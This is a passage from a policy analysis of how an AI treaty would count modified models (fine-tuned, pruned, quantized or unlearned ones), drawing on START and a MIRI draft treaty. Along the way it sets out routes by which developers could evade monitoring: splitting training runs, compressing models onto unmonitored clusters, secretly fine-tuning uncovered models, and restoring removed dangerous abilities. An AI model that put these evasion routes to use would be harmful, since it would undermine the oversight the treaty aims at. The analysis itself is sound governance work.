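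| Return to coverage | One recovery of the ability that testers can repeat brings the model and all its copies back at once | START's immediate counting of upgrades |

If the other party's testers failed to restore the ability within 30 days, or never came, the converted model would provisionally leave coverage. The model would stay covered if the developer refused them access. A hostile government could therefore delay a conversion by a month but could not block it without evidence, and a developer could not benefit from obstructing the tests.

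The 1 percent standard is harder to defend, because the protection it gives depends on who is trying to restore the ability. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, 1 percent is 6 × 10²³. Running at full speed, that much training would take an outsider about 440 days on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, but would take a developer with 10,000 such chips about 17 hours.

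Raising the percentage would not solve this. Even if restoring the model took as much computation as its original training, a developer with 10,000 chips could do it in about 70 days. A standard based on computation constrains the owner only if inspectors also monitor the owner's large clusters. Without that monitoring, it still limits what thieves and customers can do with a converted model.

Most published conversion methods would fail a 1 percent standard. Ordinary unlearning can usually be undone far below that level, and results for careful filtering of training data range from well below it to somewhat above. Drafters could lower the standard so that more methods pass, but they would then give credit for changes that a determined customer could easily undo. It seems better to approve few conversions at first and see whether the methods improve.

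### The six cases

Five of the six cases are variants of one hypothetical covered model. It has 500 billion weights and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations by the 6ND rule of thumb. The register lists it because it can give expert help with making a nerve agent. Its country already has ten covered models. The remaining case starts from a smaller model, trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, that the treaty does not cover.

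| Modification | Verdict | Reason | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning on medical records | Covered, under the parent's entry | It leaves the knowledge of nerve agents in place | Notification, because outsiders cannot tell a medical run from a chemical one |
| Continued training with 40 percent of the original computation | Covered, with a new entry | The change exceeds one third | Notification, because developers could split the work among several companies |
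| Half the weights pruned | Covered, under the parent's entry | A smaller model may keep most of its abilities | Continued reporting, because the file is easier to copy and hide |
| Four-bit quantization | Covered, under the parent's entry | It is nearly the same model | Continued reporting, because anyone with the weights can do it |
| Knowledge of nerve agents removed | Covered until it passes the retraining test; the original counts either way | A model can fail to answer and still hold the knowledge | Reversibility standard, because most known methods fail it |
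| Uncovered model fine-tuned past the capability line | Covered as soon as the developer saves the new weights | It now has a listed ability | Notification, because nobody had to log work on an uncovered model |

The medical model is the easiest case to decide and would probably be the most common. Fine-tuning on 500 million tokens of hospital records would use about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, one part in 40,000 of the original training. The hospital's note-taking assistant has the same status as the original model, which can help make nerve agents, because it is that model with some extra training, and a staff member who asked it about chemistry might well get an answer. The hospital might reasonably complain about this, but it could still use the assistant through the developer's guarded servers without holding the weights.

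Checking the developer's log would raise a privacy problem, since inspectors would want to see the training data, which concerns patients. For the larger runs it monitors, the MIRI draft gives inspectors supervised access to the data at the training site or through an approved secure system. The site logs what they look at, and they may not remove storage devices. The same rule would work here, though inspectors could sample only a small fraction of the runs.

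Continued training with 40 percent of the original computation would take another 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 28 days on 10,000 H100s at full speed. A run of this size is hard to hide, and both governments could probably agree on whether it had happened. The developer's main difficulty would be the limit of ten, because the new model needs its own entry. Before the training began, the country would have to free a place by eliminating a covered model and convincing inspectors that no copy of it survived. The MIRI draft would prohibit the run.

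The verdict could still be wrong in substance, since a long training run on familiar text may barely change a model. This error is tolerable in a treaty because it only makes the count too high, and the developer can avoid it by skipping the wasteful run.

Pruning and quantization get the same verdict, but they matter because they let more copies of a model fit on the same hardware, which the register does not show. At 16 bits per weight, the original takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and a cluster of 16 H100s has 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory. Ignoring the working memory needed to run a model, the cluster can hold one copy of the original, two of the pruned model or five of the 4-bit one. If the treaty leaves clusters of this size unmonitored, a cheat can run more copies on each cluster by compressing the model. A rule that released compressed models because they were weaker would therefore release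 the versions that are easiest to misuse in secret.

Pruning ruins some models, and they would still count under the presumption. A developer could use the conversion procedure to prove that a model is ruined, but few would bother because a ruined model has no customers.

Removing one field of knowledge is the only one of the six changes that could take a model out of coverage. The register has to record the grounds for listing each model, because a conversion can end coverage only if it removes every listed danger. A real model of this size would probably be listed for cyberattacks as well, and deleting its knowledge of chemistry would not change that entry. The treaty could then lift only the duties attached to chemistry, such as screening customers' questions about it, which is much less than a developer who paid for a conversion would hope for. Even if the conversion removed every listed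 danger, it would not free one of the country's ten places, because the original model still counts.

Fine-tuning an uncovered model is the hardest case. If pushing the smaller model past the capability line took 10²⁰ operations, one hundredth of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold, a single H100 could do it in about 28 hours. The model would clearly count because it has the capability, but probably nobody outside the company would know. Treaty parties would mostly learn of such models from whistleblowers, from tests of models already on sale, or after somebody had used one.

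This case also shows an inconsistency in the procedure. A converted model stays covered if testers can restore its dangerous ability with 6 × 10²³ operations. By the same reasoning, the smaller model should have been covered before anyone modified it, since 10²⁰ operations were enough to make it dangerous. Applied consistently, the standard would cover many ordinary models, including some that people can already download.

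START partly supports the uneven rule. It made owners prove that a bomber deserved a lower count, but it did not count every large aircraft that could have become a bomber. A developer seeking credit for a conversion is similarly asking the other party to relax, and can fairly bear a heavier burden of proof. But a cargo aircraft takes years to turn into a useful bomber, and the smaller model took a day. The drafters would have to choose between a very broad treaty and one that leaves out models a day's work from the line. A tolerable compromise would be to put the parent model on a watch list once someone had shown how easily it could cross the line, and to make developers log any training of it.

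### Who would decide, and how fast

A conversion would take about seven weeks from notice to provisional release if the work took a few days. Most of the decisions should need no vote. A joint technical body, with staff from both parties, would run the agreed tests and record the result. If a tester later claimed to have recovered the ability, the body would repeat the attempt on a sealed copy, perhaps within five days. The MIRI draft gives a government the same time to answer another's concern, after acknowledging it within 36 hours. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days.

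Hiring the testers may be harder than defining their powers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A treaty that relies on testers to outwit developers would need to pay them more than those inspectors earn, or borrow them from AI companies, which have an interest in the result.

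The parties would also have to revise the tests, and arms treaties let their commissions make some changes of this kind without a formal amendment. Under START, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination*, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission could agree on changes to the conversion protocol unless they affected substantive rights or obligations, which required an amendment. New START gave its Bilateral Consultative Commission the same power over its protocol. The CFE Treaty's Joint Consultative Group could update lists of equipment and settle minor technical matters, but the member states had to confirm larger improvements. The group worked by consensus, so any member could hold up a change.

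The agreed elimination procedure did not fit the B-2 bomber, which has no tail to cut off. The negotiators recorded in an agreed statement that eliminating a B-2 would have to wait until the commission agreed on another method. The statement made the same provision for mobile missiles with a liquid-fuelled stage. The wait mattered little to the United States, which did not want to scrap any B-2s because they were new.

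A model that kept learning from its users after release would pose a similar problem. The procedure above records a hash at the end of the conversion, and this model's hash would be out of date within minutes. Under the B-2 rule, the model would stay covered until the technical body agreed on another way to identify and test it. The delay would do more harm than it did for the B-2, since the model might be obsolete before the body finished. The party that wants the model removed from the count should still bear the delay, because that party has the strongest reason to propose a workable method.

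The phrase "substantive rights or obligations" would be hard to apply in a treaty on models. Adding test questions or approving a new unlearning method looks like a technical change. But if the parties cut the reversibility standard from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, they would release models that had failed the day before. That looks like a change of obligation, even though only one number has changed. The drafters should therefore list the numbers that the technical body may change by itself.

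The larger problem is that AI changes faster than treaty procedures do. New START's commission was due to meet at least twice a year. On that schedule, a developer who proposed a method just after one session might wait almost six months for the next. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, while the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures from 1997 still largely hold. The dispute over the converted B-52Hs had run for five years, or two and a half to ten of those cycles, when Russia suspended New START, and the commission never publicly resolved it.

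The MIRI draft allows faster changes. The head of its technical body can change the training thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China, approves it by consensus. A conversion procedure could use this rule to make tests stricter. For example, if somebody discovered that an unlearning method failed when a model was quantized to 4 bits, the body could suspend conversions by that method the same day. It should need both governments' consent to make a test easier, because a mistake there might give weights to people who would never return them.

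Governments may resist giving even this much power to experts. Finke warns that states could see an expert council on AI risk as a limit on their sovereignty and refuse to join the agreement. That council would have the power to judge the overall danger from AI, a much broader question than whether a retraining test succeeded. A body that applies agreed numbers to one model at a time should be easier to accept, though a government whose conversion had just been rejected might still object.

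### Regulating chips, facilities or developers instead

This procedure exists to decide the status of models. Many researchers would rather control what developers need to make models, in which case hardly anyone would have to ask whether a particular derivative counted.

Chips are the most popular candidate. A chip is a physical object that its owner cannot copy, and few companies can make advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because those centres may be hard to find and developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites. They also describe a control that works whatever model the chips are running. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside world. The group could still answer users' questions but could not contribute efficiently to a much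 larger training run.

The MIRI draft adopts this approach. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster above the 16-chip limit into declared facilities, where the parties would monitor its use. The draft has a considerable advantage over the procedure above because it needs no register of derivatives, no conversion tests and no theory of when a pruned model is still the same model.

How well chip controls work depends on which danger the parties fear. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, which it expects to require a lot of computation under current methods. The continued training in the six cases needs thousands of chips, so chip controls would catch it without any rule about models. But they would miss the fine-tuning that took 28 hours on one chip, and they would not stop anyone from pruning or rounding a model to fit a small cluster. If the parties fear a model that can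 explain how to make a nerve agent, controls on large clusters come too late once such a model exists.

A cluster within the limit of 16 chips, which nobody monitors, could also be used for illegal post-training. By MIRI's calculation, 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, which is slow enough that somebody might notice. But they would reach the 10²³ limit on post-training in about 73 days. Scher and colleagues note that the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued despite the draft's ban on research into better algorithms, then after two years the cluster could get the same improvement in about eight days.

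Regulating developers would simplify some of the cases. If a treaty required every licensed company to guard all its models and log all its training, the company's medical assistant would get the same protection as its parent model, and nobody would have to decide whether the two were the same model. The number of people to watch is also manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. Regulating developers would also cover small fine-tuning runs inside those companies, which chip controls miss, but only if staff kept honest logs or reported colleagues who did not. If a licensed company wanted to sell a model's weights to an unlicensed company, however, the treaty's parties would again have to decide what kind of model it was.

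Released weights are the hardest problem for all these alternatives. Once a developer has published a model, anyone can download it, and the copies remain after the developer loses its licence or inspectors seal its data centre. The MIRI draft treaty is designed around chips and training runs, but it still needed a separate limit on post-training to cover changes to models already in circulation.

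Governments can declare that a published model is covered, but they cannot inspect every computer that might hold a copy. The declaration would bind companies that host the model for customers, which is useful because many people would rather rent a model than run one themselves, but it would do almost nothing about private copies.

A model's status matters most just before the developer publishes the weights, when the parties can still act on it. The illustrative procedure is also most dangerous at this point. If testers recover the nerve-agent knowledge six months after a conversion, the rule on return to coverage works only if the developer can take the model out of service, which is impossible once the weights are published. A provisional release should therefore let the developer sell access to the converted model but not publish it. Publication would need a stricter test, with a larger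 budget and more time for the testers. Few converted models would pass it today, given how cheaply researchers have restored abilities that others removed.
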